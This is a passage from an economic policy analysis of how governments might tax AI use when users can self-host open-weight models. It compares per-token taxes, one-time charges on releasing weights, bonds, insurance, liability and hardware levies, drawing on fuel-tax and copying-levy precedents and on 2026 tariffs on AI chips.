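The people in the bottom rows can also switch most easily, because they already use an open-weight model and would lose no quality by running it themselves. Without a tax, self-hosting gpt-oss-120b at ML6's costs breaks even at about 330 billion tokens a month, which is probably more than the $22,000 system could process. A 50-cent tax lowers the break-even point to 39 billion. A per-token tax could therefore push people who had chosen the cheapest taxable option into self-hosting, while barely affecting those who use the most capable closed models.

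Cuban's plan avoids this by exempting open-source models and inference on personal devices. But if the exemption covers open-weight models on APIs, a user could escape the tax without self-hosting, by choosing another model from the same list. The untaxed share could then grow much faster than one would expect from the cost of servers.

Unlike a percentage tax, a fixed charge per token also goes out of date quickly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites an estimate that prices per token have fallen about two-hundredfold a year, and warns that any fixed rate would soon be either confiscatory or trivial. Other estimates are lower, but even a tenfold fall would raise a 50-cent charge on a $3 model from 17% of the price to 167%. Self-hosting would become more attractive each year even if the legislature never changed the rate.

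### Who would move first

Under the formula, self-hosting is most likely to save money for companies with large, steady workloads and engineers who already run similar systems. AT&T, for instance, processes 45 billion tokens a day, more than 30 times the untaxed break-even level in the example above. It already runs about 40% of its AI workloads on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. AT&T may not self-host all of these workloads, since it could run some of them through APIs. But a company of that size can choose self-hosting even with no tax.

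Companies that own servers with spare capacity may switch to self-hosting even sooner. They have already paid for the hardware, so an extra million tokens costs them little more than electricity. For the same reason, a company that buys servers because of a tax will probably keep using them if the legislature later repeals the tax.

Small companies with irregular use would mostly keep using hosted models and pay the tax. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, objects to a flat token tax for this reason, arguing that large firms would negotiate discounts or self-host and so strengthen their position. Many private individuals, however, could switch to running models themselves easily, though they account for few tokens. Someone who owns a good laptop needs no staff or new hardware, and Aubakirova and colleagues describe hobbyists as very sensitive to cost.

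API providers can slow these moves by absorbing part of the tax. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* models a market in which low-value users take the cheap open-source option and high-value users stay with premium models. The seller does best by lowering prices for the users in between, whom a tax might otherwise push to switch.

Companies also self-host for reasons unrelated to tax. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, argues that companies mainly want control over where their data goes, how the model behaves and what happens if a supplier changes its terms. In healthcare, law and finance, companies often cannot send data to an outside API. A hospital in that position self-hosts whether the tax is 0% or 50%, so its use belongs to the untaxed share, but the tax did not cause it. Other companies put a limited value on control, which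 acts as a discount on self-hosting. If the company with one server values privacy at $2 per million tokens, its cost of $5.35 is in effect $3.35, and a 12% tax is enough to make it self-host.

Reliability can favor either self-hosting or an API. A private system keeps working when an API provider has an outage, but it needs its own backup. ML6 estimates that a GLM-5.2 system costs $35,000 a month without a backup and $75,000 with one.

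A 2% tax would thus lead only a small group of users to switch, those who were already close to doing so. A corrective tax based on catastrophic risk could be much larger. If, for illustration, AI use creates a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the expected harm is $100 billion a year. Spread evenly over the roughly 15,000 trillion tokens a month that Menlo Ventures' figures imply, that comes to 56 cents per million tokens. This is 80% of Menlo's average price for closed models and more than four times its average for open-weight ones.

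If the expected harm were ten times as large, the tax would be $5.56. The API in the example would then cost $8.56 per million tokens, and even the company with a single server would save more than $3 per million by self-hosting. That saving would outweigh the drawbacks of a somewhat weaker model or a half-idle server. Raising the rate alone can therefore turn a nearly harmless tax into one that pushes much of its base into self-hosting.

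### How much lost use turns up elsewhere

The diversion ratio is the amount of untaxed use gained for each unit of taxed use that a tax removes:

diversion ratio = increase in untaxed use ÷ decrease in taxed use

Suppose a tax reduces taxed use from 1,000 billion tokens a month to 940 billion, while self-hosted use rises from 20 billion to 35 billion. The diversion ratio is 15 ÷ 60, or 0.25. The other 45 billion tokens are no longer used, because people have stopped giving some work to AI or now do it with fewer tokens. The ratio can exceed 1, because a company that has paid for a server has little reason to economise on tokens, and a weaker self-hosted model may need several attempts at a task that the taxed model did in one.

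Nobody has measured this ratio for AI, but there is some evidence on the denominator, the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared companies selling the same open-weight model on OpenRouter and found an elasticity of about −1.1, so a provider that raises its price by 10% loses about 11% of its tokens. Most of that loss is probably customers switching to a rival that sells the same model, and some of it comes from OpenRouter's software, which automatically favours cheaper providers. Customers couldn't escape a tax that raised every provider's price by switching in this way, so Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller.

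*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, addresses more directly where customers go. Lisk grouped models by company and price tier and estimated an average elasticity of −0.78 for each group. People who leave one closed model mostly choose another closed model. When one group's price rose by 10%, use of another group of the same kind (open or closed) rose by about 1.3%, while use of a group of the other kind rose by less than 0.1%.

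Lisk's estimates also imply how much a tax on everything at once would reduce use. In his model, the elasticity of total use is the price coefficient multiplied by the share of the market outside the products he studied, which gives −0.211 × 0.5, or about −0.11. A 2% tax would then reduce use by about 0.2%. The weak point is the 0.5, which Lisk assumed because OpenRouter's data don't show what people do instead of using OpenRouter. That half of the market combines self-hosting, direct purchases from AI companies and not using AI, which a diversion ratio has to separate.

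Buyers' willingness to pay more for closed models also suggests a low ratio. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost six times as much as open models on average and were only about 10% better on benchmarks. Some customers paid more for a closed model that scored worse than an available open one. Nagle and Yue estimate that the market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 if those customers had switched to the better, cheaper models.

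If a sixfold price difference doesn't get most buyers to switch, an extra 2% probably won't either. Nagle and Yue suggest that buyers may stay because of switching costs, trust in known brands or reluctance to use foreign models, but their data can't separate these reasons. Benchmarks may also miss qualities that customers notice. MIT Sloan reports that Nagle thinks some of the companies' worries are valid and others rest on misconceptions. If the misconceptions fade, a tax could matter more, because many more users would be close to their break-even point.

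Large bills appear to change behaviour. 机器之心 reports that the dating company Tinder expected in January 2026 to spend about $1 million a year on AI, and by July the figure was $10 million. It has since begun sending some users' requests to open-weight models. But no tax now before Congress would raise bills nearly as much, and most companies have not gone as far as Tinder. In August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that many were experimenting with open-weight models, but the consultancy PwC did not yet see its clients using them at scale.

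All these studies describe people choosing among APIs, mostly over weeks or months and mostly while prices were falling. None includes customers who left for a private server, and no government has yet imposed a tax of this kind on a large enough scale to show whether they would. The long-run response could well be larger, since companies need time to hire engineers and rent or buy machines.

The estimates still give a rough limit on the effect of a small tax. If the elasticity of the whole market were as high as −1.1 and all the lost use moved to self-hosted machines, a 2% tax would raise an untaxed share of 2% to only about 4%. For a tax that doubled the price, the two elasticities imply that taxed use would fall by between 7% and 54%, and the studies don't show how much of that use would move to self-hosted machines.

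## Charging the publisher when weights are released

Whoever makes a model's weights available for download would pay a one-time charge on release. Users couldn't avoid this charge by self-hosting, because it would be due before they chose between an API and a private server. Until release, the developer controls every copy of the weights, and the state can normally find the developer. Afterwards, nobody can recall all the copies, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out.

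A release charge needs a base other than the price, because a percentage tax on a free download raises nothing. If the publisher sold the file for a dollar, a 3% tax would raise three cents, and most open licences would let the first buyer give copies away.

### Proposals so far

No legislature or scholar appears to have proposed charging publishers when they release weights. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) reviews the plans before Congress in August 2026. They include taxes on data centres' receipts and electricity, on tokens and on AI companies' shares, but none on publication itself. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys taxes on corporate income, on purchases of AI services and on specific AI activities. A release charge would fit in the last group.

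The debate about open weights has mostly been about whether developers should be allowed to release them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that proposals to ban the release of sufficiently powerful models have circulated widely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would instead sort models into tiers and let developers publish more or less openly depending on demonstrated safety, but neither approach would charge developers for a release.

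H.R. 10044 probably wouldn't tax a free release either, although it covers publishers. Anyone who develops a qualifying foundation model is a "covered person" under the bill, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). But both of the amounts that PolicyRisk describes would be zero, because the publisher receives no payment for a free download and processes no tokens when someone copies a file. (A developer that gives weights to its own subsidiary might owe something, because the bill counts certain transactions between related companies.) The special rule for open-weight models that the Office of Rep. Greg Casar describes applies to companies that deploy them, so the sponsors evidently meant to charge some users but not to charge for publication.

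U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, comes closer to charging for a release. It defines AI services as "the development, distribution, or sale" of a model whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a free release could count as distribution. However, only companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts would pay. They would give the Treasury enough new shares to own half of the company, regardless of how many models they had published. Amazon, for example, would be covered because of its data centres even if it had never released Ergo.

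### What to measure instead of a price

Training cost is probably the easiest base to audit, since developers keep records of the computing they use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a related corrective tax, on the number of operations each company uses. A common rule of thumb for a training run is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Ergo uses 55 billion parameters per token. If Amazon trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the run took about 10^25 operations, which is the threshold in Sanders's bill. At $1 per quintillion (10^18) operations, Amazon would owe about $10 million when it published the weights.

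Training cost is a poor guide to harm, though. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so the charge on a given level of capability would fall each year. Sanders's bill requires the Treasury to adjust its threshold annually for this reason. A developer can also make a model safer without making it cheaper to train. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. A charge on training cost would not have been reduced for this change.

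If the charge were based on assessed capability, at $250,000 for each percentage point on the hacking test (again an invented rate), the cut would have saved Moonshot about $2.4 million. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the test, and users can often restore a missing skill with further training.

The state would also need to test models before release, which American policy does not currently require. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the August 2026 guidelines ask only the makers of the most capable closed American models to submit them voluntarily for testing, and exempt American companies that publish open weights.

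The law could instead assign the release a market value, much as H.R. 10044 values tokens that a company doesn't sell, but it is hard to decide what to value. A rival might pay a great deal for the sole right to a model, but once the weights are public, another copy is worth nothing. Another option is to value the model's expected use. If people will process 20 trillion tokens on the model over its life, at Menlo's average open-weight price of $0.13 per million, the use is worth $2.6 million and a 2% tax on it is $52,000. That might work for a tax meant to raise revenue, but the amount is unrelated to the damage the model may cause.

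### Charging for expected harm

A corrective charge would add up the harm the state expects from use that no other tax covers:

release charge = sum over years t of (U_t × h) ÷ (1 + r)^t

U_t is the expected untaxed use in year t, in millions of tokens, starting at t = 0 for the first year. The harm per million tokens is h, and r is the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later harm. U_t excludes tokens that API providers process if a corrective deployment tax already covers them, since the state would otherwise charge for the same harm twice.

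Suppose self-hosters process 10 trillion tokens on a new model in its first year, their use halves every year as better models appear, and each million tokens causes $0.10 of harm.

| Year | Untaxed tokens | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | 5 trillion | $500,000 |
| 3 | 2.5 trillion | $250,000 |
| All later years | 2.5 trillion | $250,000 |
| **Total** | **20 trillion** | **$2,000,000** |

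Discounting at 5% a year lowers the total only to about $1.9 million, because most of the use comes early.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the harm is 1,000 times greater, perhaps because the model turns out to be a real help to people building weapons. The charge before discounting is then 0.99 × $2 million + 0.01 × $2 billion, or about $22 million. Other probabilities give very different results:

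| Chance that harm is 1,000 times greater | Charge | Part due to the unlikely case |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | None |
| 0.1% | $4 million | 50% |
| 1% | $22 million | 91% |
| 5% | $102 million | 98% |

The charge therefore depends mainly on the unlikely case. An agency could measure everyday fraud and spam carefully and still set the charge wrong by a factor of 25, depending on whether it put the chance of disaster at 0.1% or 5%. Specialists don't agree on such a precise figure. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites a poll in which AI experts were split on whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction.

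The charge also depends on the estimate of use, and the example's 10 trillion tokens is modest. The low estimate of self-hosting is about 2% of 15,000 trillion tokens a month, or 3,600 trillion a year. A model with a tenth of that in its first year would have 36 times the use in the example, and its publisher would owe about $790 million.

The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes the marginal risk of open release, which is the risk beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. If Amazon publishes a model when Moonshot and Mistral have already published similar ones, many of its users would otherwise have run one of those. The harm that Amazon's release adds may then be close to zero, even if people do a lot of damage with its model. If the charge covered only added harm, each publisher could argue that people would otherwise have used the others' models, and together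 the publishers would pay for much less harm than their models cause. A charge on all use of each model avoids this, but makes Amazon pay for harm that would have happened even if it had stayed out of the market.

### Whom one country could charge

Three companies in three countries published large models in the last quarter of 2026. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in early November and Ergo on 1 December. An American tax authority would be in a very different position with each publisher:

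| Model | Publisher | What the United States could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | The company itself |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Its sales to American customers |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | Its sales to American customers and any licence fees that American companies pay it |

If the United States acted alone, Amazon would pay the charge and might stop publishing weights. Kimi is well ahead of Ergo on Raschka's measure, so an American self-hoster who lost Ergo could download a better model from China. Kimi would need more hardware, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places it in the "3T" class, or roughly 3 trillion parameters, compared with Ergo's 1.1 trillion. Mistral's Large 4 is much closer to Ergo in size. The charge would therefore do little to reduce self-hosting, though it would reduce the number of American models that people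 self-host.

Governments have some leverage over foreign publishers, because many of them sell paid services. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes that publishers of free weights still earn money in several ways. Moonshot, for instance, sells API access and subscriptions. A government could require publishers to pay the release charge before selling to its residents. That works as long as the charge is smaller than the profit from those sales. A publisher facing a $790 million bill might leave the market, and its weights would remain available.

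Another option is to have the download site collect the charge. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face. Because Hugging Face is an American company, Congress could require it to refuse large models until the publisher had paid, much as many states make online marketplaces collect sales tax for their sellers. But publishers could move to a Chinese site or use peer-to-peer file sharing, which has no central operator to bill.

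Peer-to-peer sharing also suits people who want to stay anonymous. In 2023 someone posted the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, as a public download. The law could charge developers for leaks, which would give them a good reason to guard their weights. But if a model were stolen, the developer would have to pay for the thief's decision to publish it, despite being the victim of the theft.

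### After the weights are out

All three models were public before any government had enacted a release charge. A retroactive charge might raise money from Amazon, but it couldn't affect how many people use the files. A charge announced in advance would also encourage developers to publish early. Models already published would matter less as they aged, though they may remain good enough for sorting documents or writing spam. If nobody published anything new for a year, self-hosters would go from about three months behind the best closed model to about fifteen.

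Derivatives are harder to charge for. Users retrain open-weight models for their own purposes and often publish the results, and some remove the original developer's safeguards. If the full charge applied to every derivative, a student who adapted Ergo to write Welsh would owe millions. Exempting derivatives would let a company pay little to publish a weak base model and leave a friendly outsider to publish the improvements. Charging only for the harm a derivative adds would be fairer, but somebody would have to assess thousands of files. Derivatives with their safeguards removed are the most likely to add harm and also the most likely to come from anonymous accounts.

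No tax should be due on exact copies, since the formula already counts their use, but the tax authority would need to recognise them. Compressing a model changes every number in the file, and a publisher can release a derivative as a small set of adjustments that users apply to the original weights. A workable law would have to define "release" to cover these cases and weights shared only with selected partners.

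Even a perfectly drafted release charge does not discourage use after release. A tax of $5 per million tokens gives the user a reason to skip a task or use fewer tokens. A release charge is a fixed cost that the publisher has already paid, so the next token costs the self-hoster only electricity. Publishers of two models with the same forecast use owe the same amount, even if one model is barely used and the other becomes the standard tool for fraud. The publisher usually knows more than the government about likely use and has an incentive to underestimate it. The state could revise the bill each year, but it would then need to measure self-hosted use, which download counts don't show.

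### What publication is worth

Freely released weights also have benefits that the publisher isn't paid for. They let researchers around the world examine a model directly, and the *International AI Safety Report* says they aid research and innovation as well as misuse. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* describes the argument that they check the power of large technology companies and spread the economic benefits of AI more widely. It also reports that since 2023 the number of developers publishing open-weight models has grown faster than the number making closed ones.

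A corrective charge based only on harm leaves out these benefits. On Menlo's averages, open-weight tokens cost $0.57 less per million than closed ones. At that rate, users would save $11.4 million on the 20 trillion tokens in the example. That is more than the $2 million of ordinary harm and about half of the $22 million that includes the unlikely disaster. The figure is rough, because some of the saving is just profit that closed providers lose and because self-hosters' costs differ from API prices. But it suggests that the right policy for a model with no serious chance of disaster may be a subsidy instead of a charge.

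The charge might also stop publishers from releasing weights at all, when the aim was only to put a price on doing so. A provider can respond to a token tax by selling somewhat fewer tokens, but a publisher must either pay the whole charge or keep the weights private. Since downloads earn it nothing, it would have to recover the money through other benefits of the release, such as API sales, recruits or reputation. Amazon could pay $22 million without much trouble, but a university group could not, even if its model did more good per token. Over time, the charge would probably leave publication to the largest companies, weakening the check on them that supporters of open weights value.

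The objection that a charge would end publication is strongest for ordinary models and much weaker for a model that might help someone kill large numbers of people. Ending publication of such a model may be the right result, and a legislature that thinks so could ban the release without working out what to charge for it. A charge is therefore better than both free release and a ban only in a fairly narrow range of cases.

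### Licences, bonds, insurance and liability

Some publishers already require certain users to pay or meet other terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The licence for its successor, K3, is stricter. According to the technology blog Interconnected, a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot to resell K3 as a cloud service. Almost every cloud platform that resells models has more revenue than that.

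Unlike a free download, such agreements involve a payment that can be taxed. An American cloud company, for example, could withhold tax from the fees it pays Moonshot. But resellers are API providers, which a deployment tax already covers. An insurer that runs K3 on its own claims files isn't reselling it, so it needs no agreement under this clause. To narrow the gap, a government would have to persuade or require publishers to charge large internal users too.

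Large companies would mostly comply, since using unlicensed software is a legal risk and the publisher has a reason to look for violations. Criminals would ignore the licence. European publishers might also resist, because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they are monetised, as *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) explains.

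A bond would deal better with use that nobody can forecast. The publisher would deposit, say, $22 million and get back whatever remained after ten years of claims. If the model did no harm, the publisher would lose only the interest, about $1.1 million a year at 5%. But a bond of this size would cover only about 1% of the $2 billion in harm in the example's bad case. A $2 billion bond would cover all of it, but few publishers could post one.

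Compulsory insurance can spread that loss over many publishers. The insurer would charge a premium based on the same expected harm, plus its own costs, and might require safety tests before offering cover. It would have to collect the whole premium at release, because a publisher that stopped paying later couldn't withdraw the weights. Insurers would also have almost no claims history to work from, and a single widely used model could produce claims in many places at once. They would probably cap their cover well below $2 billion and leave the rest to the state.

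Holding publishers liable doesn't require a forecast of harm, because a court decides the amount after the harm occurs. The licence Moonshot modified for K2 disclaims liability, but a fraud victim who never accepted the licence wouldn't normally be bound by it. However, because of bankruptcy, a publisher with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that. In the example, its expected liability is about $2.5 million, against expected harm of $22 million, so the threat of a lawsuit would reflect little of the disaster that makes up most of the expected harm.

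Victims would also have to show which model caused the damage. The *International AI Safety Report* considers robust watermarks infeasible for open-weight models, because users can remove them. A victim of a deceptive message may therefore be unable to tell whether it came from Ergo, Kimi or a closed model. The same problem would hinder claims against a bond or an insurance policy.

In the United States, a release charge has one political advantage over these alternatives. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, while most bills need a larger majority in the Senate. Rules on insurance and liability would probably need that larger majority, because their effect on the budget is incidental.

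## Charging the chips and devices

Every self-hoster needs a machine that someone has to make, import or sell. A government could charge a one-off levy when the machine is sold, or require chips to record how much work they do and charge the owner for the total. Customs offices could start collecting a one-off levy fairly quickly, and Ramzanali lists two versions, a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Charging for recorded work would require hardware that nobody yet sells for this purpose.

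The main attraction of a levy is that few parties would have to pay it to the state. A handful of companies design nearly all AI accelerators, and a few dozen brands sell most of the world's phones and laptops, while users number in the billions. The manufacturer or importer would add the levy to the price, so a self-hoster would pay it without filing a return or telling anyone what the machine was for.

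### Price, speed or memory

The simplest tax base is the machine's price, which customs officers already record for imports. A percentage charge also rises with the value of each machine as manufacturers pack more into it. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), an analysis by a technology industry lobby, finds that the number of processing units the United States imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. On those imports, a fixed charge per machine would have raised 9% less in 2025 than in 2019, while a percentage charge would have raised at least three times as much.

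A levy could instead depend on computing speed. The American government already has a measure for this, which it uses in tariffs and export controls and calls total processing performance:

performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-add steps per second × bits per number

The 2 is there because each step involves two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers scores 16,000.

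For someone running a language model only for their own use, memory matters more than speed. A levy per gigabyte of memory would rise with the size of the largest model the machine can hold.

The choice matters most for machines that people use at home. Each levy in the table below has a rate that comes to $3,000 on a server accelerator. The table applies the same rate to a gaming card and to a desktop computer whose GPU can use all of its memory. The prices and specifications are rounded but close to those of real products.

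| | Server accelerator | Gaming card | Large-memory desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $30,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Performance score | 16,000 | 6,400 | 600 |
| Memory | 140 GB | 32 GB | 128 GB |
| **Levy by price** | $3,000 | $200 | $400 |
| **Levy by speed** | $3,000 | $1,200 | $113 |
| **Levy by memory** | $3,000 | $686 | $2,743 |

A levy on speed would add 60% to the price of the gaming card, which most buyers use for games, but less than 3% to the price of the desktop, which can run much larger models. A levy on memory would better target self-hosters, adding nearly 70% to the price of the desktop, but video editors buy such machines too. Owners of ordinary PCs can also add memory later, so the state would have to tax memory modules as well. A levy set as a percentage of the price would track AI use less closely than a levy on memory, but it would probably be the hardest of the three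 to avoid by redesigning the product.

### Light users pay the most per token

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the state charges $3,000 for an accelerator that can process 1.5 million tokens an hour and lasts four years, or 35,040 hours. Spread over the chip's life, the levy comes to

levy per million tokens = levy ÷ (q × hours × u)

where q (millions of tokens an hour) and u (share of capacity used) are as in the break-even formula.

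| Share of capacity used | Tokens in four years | Levy per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 42 billion | $0.07 |
| 20% | 10.5 billion | $0.29 |
| 10% | 5.3 billion | $0.57 |
| 3% | 1.6 billion | $1.90 |

The owner who uses 10% of the chip pays eight times as much per token as the one who uses 80%. The bottom row matches the system in Red Hat's example. Like a release charge, the levy adds nothing to the cost of another token, but it at least rises with the amount of hardware a self-hoster buys.

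A levy also encourages users to choose an API over self-hosting, while a deployment tax does the opposite. API providers keep their chips busy, so they would need to raise prices by only about seven cents per million tokens to cover the levy, while a self-hoster at 10% utilization would bear 57 cents. If the law let API providers subtract the levy from the deployment tax they owe, only self-hosters would bear it, as a rough substitute for the tax they avoid. For an API that charges $3 per million tokens, a 10% deployment tax would be 30 cents, close to the 29 cents in levy that a self-hoster at 20% utilization would pay.

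The match is much worse for a self-hoster at 80% use, who would still pay only seven cents. Companies that can keep their machines that busy are the most likely to leave an API because of a tax, so the levy is lowest for the users it is most important to charge.

Chips sold before the levy began would go untaxed. If the number of accelerators in use doubled every year, the old ones would make up half the total after one year and an eighth after three, so this gap might close fairly soon in data centres. It would close more slowly for home computers, whose numbers barely grow. Buyers would also stock up if the government announced the levy well in advance.

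### Refunds for people who don't run models

Gamers, scientists and film studios would pay a chip levy too, though many may never run a language model. European copyright law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many European countries let people copy music and films for private use, and compensate rights holders through a levy on blank discs, memory cards, phones and computers. The seller or importer pays the levy to a collecting society, and nobody checks what buyers copy.

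In the *Padawan* case of 2010, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may presume, without proof, that private buyers use such equipment for copying. But it may not charge the levy indiscriminately on equipment that businesses buy for clearly different purposes. Three years later, in *Amazon v Austro-Mechana*, the court let countries charge every sale first and repay professional buyers afterwards, provided that practical difficulties justify charging everyone and that buyers can get the refund without excessive trouble. In 2016 the court ruled against Italy's scheme, because sellers to businesses could get an exemption only by negotiating with the collecting society, and only the final user could claim a refund.

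Refunds work badly when the sums are small. A firm that buys 20 laptops with a €5 levy on each can claim back €100, which may be worth less than the time it takes to fill in the forms. Germany avoids some of this work by charging businesses a lower levy. Its collecting societies' tariffs have set the levy at about €13 for a computer sold to a consumer and €4 for one sold to a business.

That solution would not work for AI, because business buyers are more likely than other buyers to run models on a large scale. A film studio claiming a refund would have to show that its accelerators render pictures and never run a language model, but its engineers could switch a machine between the two tasks in minutes. At $3,000 per accelerator, the refund would also be large enough to attract false claims.

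Copying levies were also hard to collect on purchases from abroad. Opus, a German web shop, sold blank discs to Dutch customers without paying a levy in either country, because its terms made each customer the importer. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Netherlands had to find an effective way to collect the levy, if necessary from the foreign seller. A state could likewise collect a tax on graphics cards from foreign shops, but it would have little chance of collecting it from private sellers of second-hand cards.

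### Dyed diesel and collection upstream

Diesel taxes provide better evidence on how buyers respond, because economists have measured the response. American law taxes diesel for use on roads but not for heating or farming, and heating oil works just as well in a truck. Before October 1993, a dishonest buyer could buy the untaxed fuel and drive on it. Since then, suppliers have had to dye untaxed diesel red. A diagram in GAO's *Diesel Fuel Excise Tax Change* shows tanker trucks leaving the storage terminal with either taxed clear fuel or untaxed red fuel. An inspector can detect fraud by looking at the fuel in a truck's tank.

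Marion and Muehlegger found in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation* (2007) that sales of taxed diesel rose by 26% after the change and sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. The increase was larger in states with higher tax rates and in those where audits were probably more expensive. Before the dye, heating oil sales responded much less to temperature and season than they did afterward, which suggests that a good part of the fuel sold as heating oil was going into trucks. According to GAO's *Tax Administration*, diesel tax collections rose by about $1.2 billion from 1993 to 1994, excluding the effect of a tax rate increase, and better compliance accounted for $600 million to $700 million of that.

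Evasion had also reduced the revenue gained from raising tax rates. Marion and Muehlegger estimate that, before the dye, a 10% increase in the rate raised revenue by about 6%, and would have raised it by 8.5% without evasion.

The dye did not end the fraud. Sales of kerosene and jet fuel, which suppliers didn't have to dye, rose after the change. Marion and Muehlegger take this as a sign that evaders had switched to those fuels. GAO reported that the tax authority also detected several refund scams. EPPO's *Investigation Water into Wine* (2025) describes a German case in which prosecutors suspect a criminal organisation of evading more than €137 million in excise duties in the diesel trade.

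*Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2013) examined who should send diesel tax to the state. In the early 1980s, American states were almost evenly split between collecting it from filling stations and collecting it from wholesale distributors. Over the next twenty years, many moved collection further up the supply chain, each at a different time. The study used the timing of these moves to compare prices and revenue before and after. When a state moved collection upstream, the pump price included more of the tax and the state's revenue rose.

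In textbook theory neither should happen, since it makes no difference which side of a market sends in the money. Kopczuk and colleagues explain the result by evasion. In their basic model, competition forces filling stations to pass on what they gain by evading, so that each extra cent of tax raises the pump price by

1 − (gallons on which sellers evade ÷ gallons sold)

cents. If stations evade tax on a fifth of their gallons, a ten-cent increase adds only eight cents at the pump. Suppliers are harder to evade through because there are fewer of them. Checking a company's books has a fixed cost, so an authority can watch a few large suppliers for much less than it would spend on thousands of stations. Filling stations have one advantage as tax collectors, which is that nearly all the fuel they sell is for driving. A supplier can more easily lie about what the fuel is for or which state it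 is going to.

The case for collecting upstream applies well to chips. A tax authority would do better to charge manufacturers and large importers than computer shops. As with fuel, it is hard to tax chips according to their purpose, because the same chip can run a game in the evening and a language model overnight. Chips also have no equivalent of the dye that marks fuel for particular uses.

The closest precedent for restricting a chip to untaxed uses is probably Nvidia's attempt in 2021 to keep cryptocurrency miners away from its gaming cards. It sold cards that ran at about half speed when they detected Ethereum mining. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 mining programs could get around it almost entirely. People would make the same effort to unlock a card that deliberately ran language models slowly. Such a limit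 could also affect games, which use AI arithmetic to sharpen their images. If the levy covered only server accelerators, some companies would avoid it by filling racks with gaming cards.

Buyers could also avoid the levy by smuggling, since a $30,000 accelerator fits in a suitcase. American export controls give some idea of how far buyers will go to get chips they can't buy legally. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its licence requirements to five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The same rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries (이 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). A levy of a tenth of the price would be a much weaker motive for smuggling than a ban, because buyers could pay it and get the chips legally. The motive would be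 much stronger if the levy doubled the price.

### American chip tariffs in late 2026

The United States already charges for some AI chips at the border. A 25% tariff took effect on 15 January 2026, under a presidential proclamation in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It covers chips whose speed and memory bandwidth both fall within one of two narrow bands, and machines that contain them:

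| Performance score | Memory bandwidth | Main chip in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s | AMD MI325X |

Supply Chain Dive names these two chips as the main targets, citing a White House fact sheet. Both bands have an upper limit, so importers pay nothing on faster chips. Nvidia's newer B200, with a score of about 36,000, is outside both bands, and so is the older H100, whose memory is too slow. A tax on AI use would not need such a ceiling. The proclamation also rules out refunds for importers who re-export the chips. The bands are therefore probably meant mainly to collect 25% on H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China.

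Seven kinds of use within the United States are exempt from the tariff: data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector. Consumer electronics include gaming and personal computers, so neither gamers nor people who run models on a PC pay it. The exemption for data centres is worth by far the most. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that, because of this exemption, importers paid little or no tariff on $143.2 billion of processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026.

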